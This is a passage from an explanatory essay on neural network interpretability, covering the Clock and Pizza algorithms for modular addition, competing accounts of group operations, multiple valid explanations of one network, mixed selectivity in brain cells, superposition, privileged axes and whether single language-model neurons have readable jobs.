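This difference let Zhong and colleagues tell the methods apart in networks that gave the same answers. They compared a standard transformer with one whose attention they had fixed to weight both numbers equally. In the network with fixed attention, the score of the right answer depended strongly on a − b, as the Pizza predicts. When they reduced this network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its outputs and the Clock formula about 75%. The reduced network got only 33% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at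 particular values of a − b. With three circles, it got 91% right.

A second test compared the effects on the output of nudging each input's vector. The Pizza algorithm depends only on the average of the two vectors, so in a network that uses it, the two effects should be the same. They were 99% similar in the network with fixed attention and 33% similar in the standard transformer.

Which method a network learns depends on its architecture. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention does well. The Pizza needs only absolute values, and a pair of neurons can supply one, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention continuously:

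attention used = α × (learned attention) + (1 − α) × (equal attention)

As α rose from 0 to 1, networks switched fairly abruptly from the Pizza to the Clock. Wider networks switched at higher values of α, perhaps because extra width helps the other layers more than it helps attention. Some networks seemed to use the Pizza on some circles and the Clock on others.

The network with fixed attention also contained three extra circles that worked well on the pairs its main circles handled badly. On their own, the main circles gave 99.7% accuracy and the extra ones 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles helped early in training and became less important as weight decay pruned the network. If so, the extra circles are the kind of leftovers Saphra warned about.

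### Matrices or cosets

Researchers also disagree about how networks combine rearrangements. If three cups stand in a row, one shuffle followed by another always has the same result as some single shuffle, and the network has to output that single shuffle. Mathematicians call a set of operations with this property (and a few others) a group. The numbers used in modular addition form a simpler group.

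Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks represent each operation as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiply the matrices. If R(a) is the matrix for operation a, the score for a candidate c is

score(c) = trace[R(a) R(b) R(c)⁻¹]

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the formula gives 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Clock's score multiplied by two. For the cups, the matrices can simply record where each cup goes. The score is then the number of cups that c puts in the right place, so the correct shuffle scores 3.

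Stander and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained in the same way and concluded that the networks use cosets. For the cups, a coset can be the set of all shuffles that move the first cup to a given position. If one shuffle moves the first cup to third position, and the next moves whatever is in third position to second, then the combined shuffle moves the first cup to second position. Only two of the six possible shuffles do that, and tracking one more cup determines which of the two is the answer.

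Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this conflict to motivate their framework. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, consider the matrix account refuted. But the compact proofs described earlier showed that neither account was precise enough to guarantee a useful level of accuracy, so the coset account may also need repair.

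### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits are all versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you split a calculation into smaller ones. To add 9 and 5 modulo 12, for example, you can work with remainders after division by 3 and by 4. The sum has remainder 2 in both cases. The numbers below 12 with remainder 2 after division by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those with remainder 2 after division by 4 are 2, 6 and 10. Only 2 is in both lists, so the answer is 2.

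Each list is a coset, and a neuron can pick one out if its response rises and falls in a regular wave around the circle. With a modulus of 66, a wave that rises and falls 11 times repeats every six numbers, so the neuron responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and so on. A prime modulus such as 67 has no exact cosets. A wave that rises and falls 11 times then repeats about every 6.09 numbers, so the neuron responds strongly to 0, slightly less to 6 and less again to 12. McCracken and colleagues call the numbers that activate such a neuron an approximate coset. On their account, each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and the network combines several frequencies to find the number that fits them all.

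They also proved how many frequencies are enough. For a modulus n and m randomly chosen frequencies, the right answer beats every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

The right answer scores m. Four frequencies are enough to give an even chance of a margin at least a tenth of that score when the modulus is 113, and six are enough when the modulus is ten times as large. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

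McCracken and colleagues tested the account on transformers and MLPs with one to four layers. Nearly all neurons in the first layer received inputs that fitted a simple wave, whether the network used the Clock or the Pizza. When the researchers replaced neurons with the fitted waves, the networks still got every sum right across a wide range of training settings. Later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula. With a modulus of 66, networks tended to learn frequencies that pick out exact cosets, as expected if they were approximating the theorem.

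The evidence for a shared plan is good, but the plan leaves out steps that matter for legibility. Both ways of sorting index cards are "sorting by comparing cards", but that description doesn't specify whether the half-sorted cards lie in two ordered piles. Similarly, the general account predicts that a network will use a handful of frequencies, but not that a network running the Pizza algorithm will have trouble with opposite numbers. Predicting when the network is likely to fail requires the more detailed description. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that the general account is also unproven beyond the groups that researchers have studied, and they do not know why networks that learn their own input vectors use so few frequencies.

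### What separately trained networks share

How alike two networks seem also depends on what researchers compare. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and colleagues studied recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time and carry information forward. More complex tasks made the networks' activity over time more alike but their weights less alike. Larger networks were more alike in both respects. A hard task may leave few workable methods but many ways to implement each one, much as in the crabs.

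In language models, researchers can compare individual units, such as the axes of the residual stream, where each axis is one place in a list of numbers. Researchers often assume that the choice of axes is arbitrary, because rotating them all together preserves the distances between activations and therefore the information they carry. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 12 models from six families.

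Researchers gave two models the same sentences and matched each unit in one model with the most strongly correlated unit in the other. They measured each pair's correlation on sentences they had not used for matching, then rotated one model's axes at random and repeated the procedure. The rotation lowered the average correlation between one small Pythia model and the others from 0.27 to 0.25, whereas it would have made no difference if the axes were arbitrary. The drop was small, but it occurred in all 12 comparisons. It also occurred when they compared the models with brain scans of people reading the same sentences.

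However, the axes that models learn are far from the best possible match. De Varda and colleagues found a much higher correlation when they searched for the rotation that aligned two models most closely. Even two copies of the same Pythia model, trained from different random starting points, reached a correlation of only 0.30 with their own axes. The advantage of the models' own axes was close to zero before training and grew during training, so the models mostly learned it.

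Separately trained language models are therefore slightly similar in what their individual units respond to, and much more similar in the overall arrangement of their activations. This is modest evidence against complete degeneracy. But it only concerns what the models represent, and two models could share an axis and still use it in different calculations.

### Several explanations of one network

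Networks can solve the same task with different mechanisms. Even for a single network, several explanations can all pass the usual tests.

A common test is to swap a value between two runs of the network. Consider a network that computes XOR: given two inputs that are each 0 or 1, it outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm for this checks whether at least one input is 1 (A OR B), checks whether they are not both 1 (NOT both), and outputs 1 if both checks succeed. Suppose a researcher believes that a certain neuron stores the result of the first check. The researcher runs the network on the inputs 1 and 1, records that neuron's activation, and inserts it into a run on 0 and 0. The algorithm predicts what should happen:

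| Run | A OR B | NOT both | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Inputs 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs 0 and 0, with "A OR B" taken from the other run | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neither pair of inputs normally produces a 1, so an output of 1 after the swap is good evidence for the hypothesis. The researcher repeats this for other pairs and for every intermediate value in the algorithm. The share of swaps with the predicted result is the interchange accuracy. If it is 100%, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that changing a value in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching activations.

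In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass such tests. They trained a network to compute XOR, using two hidden layers of three neurons each so that it was small enough to search exhaustively. They tried only two algorithms: the one above, and one that checks for "A but not B" and "B but not A". Both achieved perfect interchange accuracy, and in total they found 159 perfect ways to match one or the other to the network's activations.

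They also worked in the opposite direction, looking first for circuits and then for interpretations. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they listed the ways to assign each neuron a logical operation that matched its activations. They found 45,543 in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the circuit search on networks trained to compute various logical operations and found that larger networks had more interpretations. The median rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several operations at once reduced the number, but neither that nor choosing the simplest interpretation narrowed it to one.

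These totals overstate the disagreement. Many of the explanations propose the same algorithm in different neurons, and a network with duplicate neurons will produce many such explanations. XOR also has only four possible pairs of inputs, compared with 12,769 for addition modulo 113, so a wrong account of the intermediate steps has few chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks has to show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

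### When the mapping does the work

The swap test requires a mapping, which is a rule that translates activations into the algorithm's values. The usual mappings are simple, such as "this neuron is high when A OR B is true". Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that almost any algorithm fits if there are no limits on the mapping.

For example, suppose the first layer of the XOR network responds differently to each of the four pairs of inputs. A sufficiently complicated mapping can identify the pair from the activations and compute A OR B itself, making it look as if the network had computed it. The mapping can also pass the swap test. To set both checks to 1, it only has to insert the activations that the inputs 1 and 0 normally produce, and the network will output 1 as predicted. The same method works for any algorithm that computes XOR, because the mapping carries out the algorithm itself,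 so passing the test reveals almost nothing about the network.

Limits on the mapping make the test informative again. If the mapping can only pick out single neurons, or rotate the activations and read off a few directions, it has little capacity to compute anything itself. Most wrong algorithms should then fail the test, so a success is evidence about the network. Researchers can also test the mapping on inputs they did not use to find it.

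However, a researcher who allows only directions will miss an algorithm that the network represents in some other way, so a failed test could mean either that the algorithm is absent or that the mapping was too simple. Limits also do not guarantee a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues used simple mappings throughout and still found several. They suggest further requirements, such as that an explanation account for every part of the network, including parts it would otherwise leave out. Another option is to accept several explanations as long as each supports accurate predictions and successful interventions.

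Often the most useful step is to find a case where two explanations make different predictions. The Clock and the Pizza give the same answers, so checking more sums can't distinguish them. But only the Pizza predicts lower scores for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle, so an experiment on those pairs was more informative.

### Many mechanisms, each legible

The Clock and the Pizza each take a few lines to explain, and a reader can check both by hand. A task with ten possible mechanisms could likewise have ten short explanations, so degeneracy is not evidence that networks are illegible.

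Degeneracy does weaken the inference from one network to another. A researcher who has understood a network that uses the Clock cannot assume that a slightly different network uses it too, even if both get every sum right. The mistake could be serious, because networks that behave alike in normal conditions may fail under other conditions, as the crabs' circuits do in the heat. Quick tests can help. Zhong and colleagues sorted large numbers of networks automatically by checking whether their scores depended on a − b.

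Averaging over many networks is risky because the average could describe a mechanism that none of them uses. Marder describes a similar problem with 164 simulated nerve cells. They all fired a single spike in each burst, although their electrical properties differed widely. A cell built from their average properties fired three spikes per burst.

Two of the methods are legible, but the others may not be. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest arranged them along lines or more complicated curves. McCracken and colleagues' account may cover some of these networks, since it describes how neurons respond, not how the inputs are arranged. Zhong and colleagues left the networks without circles for future work, so their study does not show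 whether the methods those networks use are as short as the two legible ones.

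## Cells and units that respond to many things at once

Many units have more than one function, although researchers looking for an algorithm often start with single units in the hope that each has only one. A cell in the frontal part of the brain, for example, may respond to a picture when the animal is following one rule but not when it is following another. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. The nearest counterpart in artificial networks is the polysemantic neuron, such as one that responds to both cats and cars.

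In *Why neurons mix*, Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) point out that training a monkey on one demanding task engages about 40% of the cells in its prefrontal cortex. If each cell could do only one job, the monkey would run out of cells after two or three tasks. But their main argument is that cells with mixed responses let the brain draw distinctions that specialised cells cannot support. This differs from superposition, in which networks share neurons to represent more features than they have neurons, and it has different consequences for legibility.

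### Why a third cell helps

Suppose one cell fires when a light is on and another fires when a tone is playing. Call their activities x and y, each either 0 or 1. A cell that receives both signals can act as a linear readout, which adds up its inputs with weights and fires if the total exceeds a threshold T:

fires if w₁x + w₂y > T

The four possible cases are the corners of a square, and the readout divides them with a straight line. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to sort four cases into "fire" and "don't fire", and a straight line can produce 14 of them. The two exceptions are exclusive-or, where the readout should fire if exactly one signal is on, and its opposite. Exclusive-or would require

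w₁ > T,  w₂ > T,  0 ≤ T  and  w₁ + w₂ ≤ T

The first two conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2T. Since T is not negative, w₁ + w₂ is also greater than T, which contradicts the last condition.

Now add a third cell that fires only when the light and the tone are both on, so that its activity is xy. A readout with weights 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of 0.5 solves the problem:

| Light (x) | Tone (y) | Third cell (xy) | x + y − 2xy | Fires? |
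|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

The third cell lifts one corner of the square out of the plane, and the four cases now form a tetrahedron. All 16 divisions become possible. If f₁₀ is the output you want for "light on, tone off", and so on for the other cases, the weights follow directly:

f = f₀₀ + (f₁₀ − f₀₀)x + (f₀₁ − f₀₀)y + (f₀₀ + f₁₁ − f₁₀ − f₀₁)xy

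The third cell has to combine the signals nonlinearly. A cell with activity 2x + 3y also responds to both signals, but it adds nothing because the readout could already compute that sum by itself. The cells in the earlier example, which mix a running total with alertness, also combine their signals linearly. Such cells are harder to interpret individually than specialised cells and don't allow the readout to compute anything more.

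The share of possible divisions that a linear readout of specialised cells can produce falls quickly as tasks become more complex. It can produce 104 of 256 with three yes-or-no variables, and 1,882 of 65,536 with four. Fusi and colleagues describe this limit in terms of dimensionality, roughly the number of independent quantities available to the readout, counting the threshold as one. Every division is possible only if the dimensionality equals the number of cases. Two variables with ten values each give 100 cases, but specialised cells provide at most 19 dimensions.

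High dimensionality also makes it harder to generalise. Imagine four cells that each fire in only one of the four cases. The cases can be divided in any way, but an animal that learns to respond to the light in silence has learned nothing about the light with the tone, because a different cell fires. With specialised cells, what it learned would carry over. Fusi and colleagues conclude that the brain has to discard irrelevant dimensions as well as create useful ones. To judge which ear hears the louder sound, for instance, it needs only the difference between the two signals.

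### When animals make mistakes

*The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti et al., 2013) looked for high dimensionality in recordings of 237 cells from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two of four pictures, one after the other. In one task it then judged whether a second sequence matched the first, and in the other it picked out the two pictures in their original order by moving its eyes. The 12 possible sequences and two tasks made 24 cases. Specialised cells could provide at most eight dimensions: one for the threshold, one for the task and three for each picture.

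The researchers estimated the dimensionality from the number of divisions that a linear readout could learn to make. The dimensionality was close to the maximum of 24 on correct trials but fell sharply on error trials, even though a readout could still identify the pictures the monkey had seen. The monkeys' mistakes therefore coincided with a loss of nonlinear mixing, not a loss of information about the pictures. This is only a correlation. A lapse of attention might independently reduce the dimensionality and cause the mistake.

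A study of mice, *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, makes that explanation less likely. The mice had to combine an earlier cue with a later one to decide which way to turn, and the correct direction was the exclusive-or of the two. In the retrosplenial cortex, the average cell carried 86% less information about the exclusive-or on error trials than on correct trials with the same cues. The mice had probably not stopped paying attention on error trials, because they completed both kinds of trial in similar times and the errors were scattered among correct trials. The study did not switch the cells off, so it does not establish that they cause the choice.

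Mixed cells can also contribute to a simpler code. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same. Some prefrontal cells responded only to a number or only to the decision, while others responded to combinations. Early in each trial, the population's activity reflected the particular numbers and their order. Later, it represented the decision in a few dimensions that did not depend on the numbers, and a decoder trained to read out "same" or "different" from some number pairs also worked on others. Someone who studied only the mixed cells might miss this simpler code.

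### Clusters or a cloud

Even if most cells are mixed, they might still come in a few types. To find out, researchers can measure how strongly each cell responds to each variable in a task and plot each cell as a point. Types would show up as clusters, while random mixing would produce a single cloud.

*A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making* (Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland, 2014) examines the posterior parietal cortex of rats making decisions about sights and sounds. Different responses were distributed randomly among the cells, with no evidence that the cells fell into types. But the population's activity occupied different dimensions while the rat was deciding and while it was moving. The same cells can therefore serve both purposes, and the two can be distinguished only in the activity of the population.

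Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, found clusters of cells with similar responses rather than a random mixture. They recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps to evaluate options, while rats made decisions that depended on both perception and reward. They grouped the cells by their responses without assuming in advance what the groups would represent, and each group matched one variable in a simple model of the rats' choices. A preliminary version of the study, *Categorical representations of decision-variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, lists reward size, the rat's confidence in its decision, and an integrated value among these variables. Hirokawa and colleagues also identified cells that send signals to the striatum, a deeper region, and found that these cells selectively carried the integrated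 value. Someone who didn't know the connections could have mistaken them for part of a random mixture.

*Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* reports a similar arrangement in monkeys. Some cells represent the value of a particular offer, some the value of the chosen option, and some the choice itself.

Whether a cell counts as mixed depends on which variables researchers plot. Suppose the value of an option is the size of the reward multiplied by the probability of getting it. A cell that tracks this value looks nonlinearly mixed when its activity is plotted against size and probability, but it responds to a single variable when plotted against value. The third cell in the example of the light and the tone responds to a mixture of two variables, yet "fires when both are on" describes it completely. Some cells that look disordered may therefore respond simply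 to a variable that researchers haven't tried. This argument is easy to overuse, because with enough time a researcher can invent a variable to fit almost any cell. Hirokawa and colleagues reduced this risk by taking their variables from a model of the rats' behaviour.

Other evidence suggests that clusters are uncommon. In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory published recordings of 621,733 cells across 279 brain areas in 139 mice. The mice turned a wheel to move a pattern to the middle of a screen. Signals related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere in the brain, and responses to reward were also widespread. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* analysed over 14,000 of these cells from 43 areas of the cortex. Cells in different areas differed in what they responded to, but clusters within an area were rare outside the primary sensory regions. Some of the mixing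 may be incidental, since a cell can receive a widespread signal, such as the one for movement, that its area does not use.

Random mixing is also easy to produce. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* simulated a reservoir, a network whose internal connections are random and fixed while only its readout learns. Nearly all of its 1,000 units (99.9%) showed mixed selectivity without being trained to. Mixed cells are therefore weak evidence that evolution favoured mixing. In a network like this, we can describe how the whole system works (random combinations followed by a learned weighted sum), but there may be no further explanation of why a particular unit responds as it does.

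Christensen, Ott and Kepecs (2022), in *Cognition and the single neuron*, call the two approaches to the frontal cortex "seemingly incompatible". Each approach may be right about a different area. The clusters come from the orbitofrontal cortex and the cloud from the parietal cortex, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

### More features than neurons

In the light-and-tone example, three cells represented two variables. In superposition, by contrast, a network represents more features than it has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. Each feature was an artificial variable that was zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Features that are usually zero are called sparse. Many properties of the world are sparse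 too. For example, most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King.

In the smallest case, two features, x₁ and x₂, have to share one dimension. The network can give them opposite signs:

h = x₁ − x₂

It then recovers the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This works as long as the two features never occur together:

| Features | Stored value h | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 0 |
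| 0 and 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 and 0 |

The mistake in the last row is interference. Without ReLU, every row would have interference, since the network would recover the first pair as 0.8 and −0.8. A purely linear network therefore never gains by sharing.

Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. If the network stores both features in the same dimension, its average squared error is p²/3. If it stores only one and outputs the average value for the other, the error is p/3 − p²/4. Sharing the dimension reduces the error by a factor of about 100 when each feature is present 1% of the time, but quadruples it when both are always present. The two errors are equal when p is 4/7.

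With more dimensions, features can also share them at other angles. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

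Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one feature has the value 1, the reading along its own direction is 1, the readings along the two neighbouring directions are cos 72° = 0.31, and the other two are −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying ReLU leaves 0.69 for the right feature and zero for the others, and slightly larger weights can restore the 0.69 to 1. But if two features that are not neighbours both have the value 1, the reading for each is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the reading for the absent feature between them is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. After the subtraction and ReLU, only the absent feature has a nonzero output.

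Large networks have room for many more features because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.03, so a few features active at once barely interfere with one another, though many would.

Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can also perform simple computations in superposition, such as taking absolute values. They suggest that a trained network may be noisily simulating a larger, sparser one in which every feature has its own neuron. They say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. In 2026, other researchers challenged the idea that superposition explains polysemantic neurons in language models.

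### What a reader would have to untangle

Nonlinear mixing and superposition can look the same in a single unit, and one system could do both, but experiments can help to separate them. Suppose a cell fires five times a second for a light and three times for a tone. If it fires eight times when both are on, it is adding the signals, and if it fires twenty times, it is responding to the combination. Under superposition, the features that share a neuron should be ones that rarely occur together, and putting them together artificially should cause specific errors, such as an absent feature appearing to be present, as in the pentagon.

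Mixed selectivity does not determine how legible a population is. If the cells mix a few variables linearly, a short description may exist, as it did for the running total. The monkeys' "same or different" decision was similarly simple, because it occupied few dimensions regardless of which numbers the monkey saw. The prefrontal activity that Rigotti and colleagues studied is harder to summarise. If 24 cases really occupy 24 dimensions, any summary with fewer dimensions loses some of the activity. A readout may still apply a short rule to that activity, such as exclusive-or. A researcher who wants a readable account may therefore do better to study what the readout computes than to catalogue what each cell responds to.

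Superposition implies that directions are better parts to interpret than individual neurons. In the pentagon, each of the five directions represents one feature, while neither of the two dimensions has a meaning by itself. If researchers can find such directions in a large network, each may have a simple meaning, but there would be more of them to interpret than there are neurons.

The connections between features are harder to clean up. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider this a central obstacle to describing how a model works in general, rather than what it does with one input. The pentagon network, for example, has 25 connections from its five input features to its five outputs. Only five of them carry a feature to its matching output, and the other 20, with strengths of 0.31 or −0.81, are interference. For a single input, most of these can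 be ignored because the features they start from are absent. A general account has to separate the useful connections from the interference, and strength alone is a poor guide to which is which. It also has to include the interference in order to predict the network's mistakes.

### Axes that recur

If cells mixed their inputs completely at random, it would not matter which cell did what. Replacing two cells whose activities are x and y with two whose activities are (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The distances between the population's responses to different inputs stay the same, so many common methods of comparing populations would not detect that two specialised cells had become two mixed ones.

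In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025; published in full in 2026), Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues tested whether real brains prefer particular axes. They found that the axes in perceptual brain areas were consistent between people. Axes were also consistent between artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same kind of input, such as images. Random mixing would not produce this agreement. With the shared axes, fewer cells had to be active at once, later cells needed fewer connections, and what the system learned generalised better under realistic constraints.

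*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that artificial networks develop neurons for particular classes of object without any information about why those objects matter to people. The importance of faces and food to people may therefore not explain why brains have cells for them. The paper proposes that the cause is structural. A function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the axes changes what the network can compute.

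Some of the axes researchers have found in brains are easy to interpret, though an axis can recur in many brains without matching any human concept. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* reports recordings from people looking at pictures of objects. In the fusiform gyrus, a region that helps to recognise objects, 41% of the visually responsive recording channels on the left and 44% on the right changed their activity steadily along some visual axis. One axis ran from natural to artificial objects. Another, elsewhere in the temporal lobe, distinguished animate from inanimate things.

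A single cell can also represent one feature with its strongest responses and another with its weakest. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that many cells in a mid-level visual area respond in a graded way between the images that excite them most and those that excite them least. This resembles the two features that share a dimension with opposite signs, but it does not show that the brain uses this arrangement to save space. A researcher who looked only at the images that excite such a cell would miss what its weakest responses represent.

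The preference for a network's own axes seems to be weaker in language models. De Varda and colleagues found a slight preference when they compared language models, but they note that the axes in perceptual brain areas and image networks are much closer to the best possible match. In language models, a readout of a linguistic property still concentrates on fewer units than it would after a random rotation, so a unit that responds to many things can still be more informative than an arbitrary direction. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may require more reuse because the same activations have to carry grammar, word meanings and reasoning at once. If so, single units should be easier to interpret in a network that recognises pictures than in one that writes text.

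## Do single neurons in language models have readable jobs?

In 2023, researchers who examined single neurons in language models could describe very few of them. By the end of 2026, researchers at several organisations were reporting that most neurons in newer models have jobs that a sentence or two can describe. The models, the tools and the definition of a "job" had all changed, so the results are hard to compare.

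Early estimates of neuron interpretability were very low. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". In its small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. That year, a project at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and later became the best-known advocate of the view that neurons are interpretable, recalls both figures. Results like these led much of the field to sparse autoencoders and similar methods, which replace neurons with learned features.

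### Circuits made of neurons

If a model's neurons were hopelessly tangled, even a simple behaviour should involve a huge number of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Let m be the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. To test a circuit, the researchers held every neuron outside it at its average activation and calculated

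faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m_full comes from the intact model and m_none from a model with every neuron held at its average. If m is 4 in the intact model, 0 with every neuron at its average and 3.8 with only the circuit working, the faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also did the reverse, holding only the circuit's neurons at their averages, which should bring the result close to zero. About 200 neurons, out of more than 450,000 in the model, were enough for a nearly perfect result on both tests.

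Earlier comparisons had found that circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were much smaller. Arora and colleagues trace this partly to a choice of what to measure. Researchers had used the numbers that come out of the MLP's second grid of weights, which has already mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The rest of the gap came from a noisy method of choosing neurons. Arora and colleagues instead scored each neuron by

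importance = (activation on "The parents" − activation on "The parent") × ∂m/∂(activation)

The first factor is how much the neuron's activation changes between the two sentences, and the second is how strongly m depends on that activation. They estimated the second factor after replacing the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations, but tested the resulting circuits in the original model. With both changes, neuron circuits were about as small and as faithful as those built from sparse autoencoder features. The neuron circuits also had no reconstruction error, because neurons are the model's own parts.

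A circuit can be small and still hard to read. A list of 200 neurons shows which ones matter for agreement but not what each one does, and 200 is a lot for a rule that fits in one sentence. Arora and colleagues did find readable steps in another task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons represented intermediate results, such as the state, and the researchers could change the model's answer by changing those neurons' activations.

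### The cat-and-car neuron again

Cammarata worked on the original study of InceptionV1 and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best-known evidence for tangled neurons, a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The two seemed unrelated, but Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

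We can test this explanation by checking whether the neuron also responds to V shapes on things that are neither cats nor cars. Without such a test, the explanation has the same weakness as some after-the-fact explanations of mixed brain cells.

The other classic example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. Olah and Cammarata had thought the network was storing "car" in a combination of neurons, and that later neurons would recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

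Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements developed later, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the retrained version. The legible networks that Cammarata trained across a 300-fold range of sizes were versions of this retrained network. In the small ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in larger ones, separate neurons responded to particular kinds. If lack of space forced networks to represent unrelated things with the same neuron, the small versions should have had many more neurons like the supposed cat-and-car neuron.

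This is good evidence that training a network on photographs does not have to produce messy neurons. But the original network's last layer is still just as messy, and people who want to understand a model usually cannot retrain it with a different architecture first.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mess to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron adds related meanings as it develops. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its meanings were unrelated.

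Superposition instead predicts that features sharing a neuron will tend to be ones that rarely occur together, whether or not they are related. But people can connect almost any two ideas by a chain of associations, so a plausible story linking a trained neuron's meanings is weak evidence for recursive generalization. Stronger evidence would be the intermediate meanings appearing in the expected order during training. Cammarata followed some of the least legible neurons in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1 and found that they spread into neighbouring meanings in this way.

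### Two poles to a neuron

Cammarata's headline estimate for language models counts "poles" instead of whole neurons. A neuron in most recent models multiplies two quantities:

a = SiLU(g) × u,  where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

Both g and u are weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream. The first acts as a gate. When g is large, SiLU(g) is close to g, and when g is well below zero, SiLU(g) is close to zero. The other quantity, u, can then make the activation positive or negative:

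| Gate (g) | Other input (u) | Activation (a) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 |
| −4 | 3 | −0.2 |
| −4 | −3 | 0.2 |

The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where a is its activation and w is a fixed vector. A strongly positive activation adds a large multiple of w, and a strongly negative one subtracts one. A neuron's poles are the two signs of its activation.

The poles also respond to different inputs. When the gate is wide open, the activation is approximately

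gu = ¼[(g + u)² − (g − u)²]

so the positive pole responds most strongly when g + u is large, and the negative pole when g − u is large. Each of these is a single direction in the residual stream. A researcher who ignores the sign may therefore mistake two simple jobs for one confused one.

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

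The 90% figure depends on how much of a neuron's activity researchers count. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It has one job if researchers count only its strongest responses, but they could list three if they include the weak ones. An automated tool also assigned this neuron unrelated jobs, because it used only the preceding text and missed that the neuron was often predicting the word "boat".

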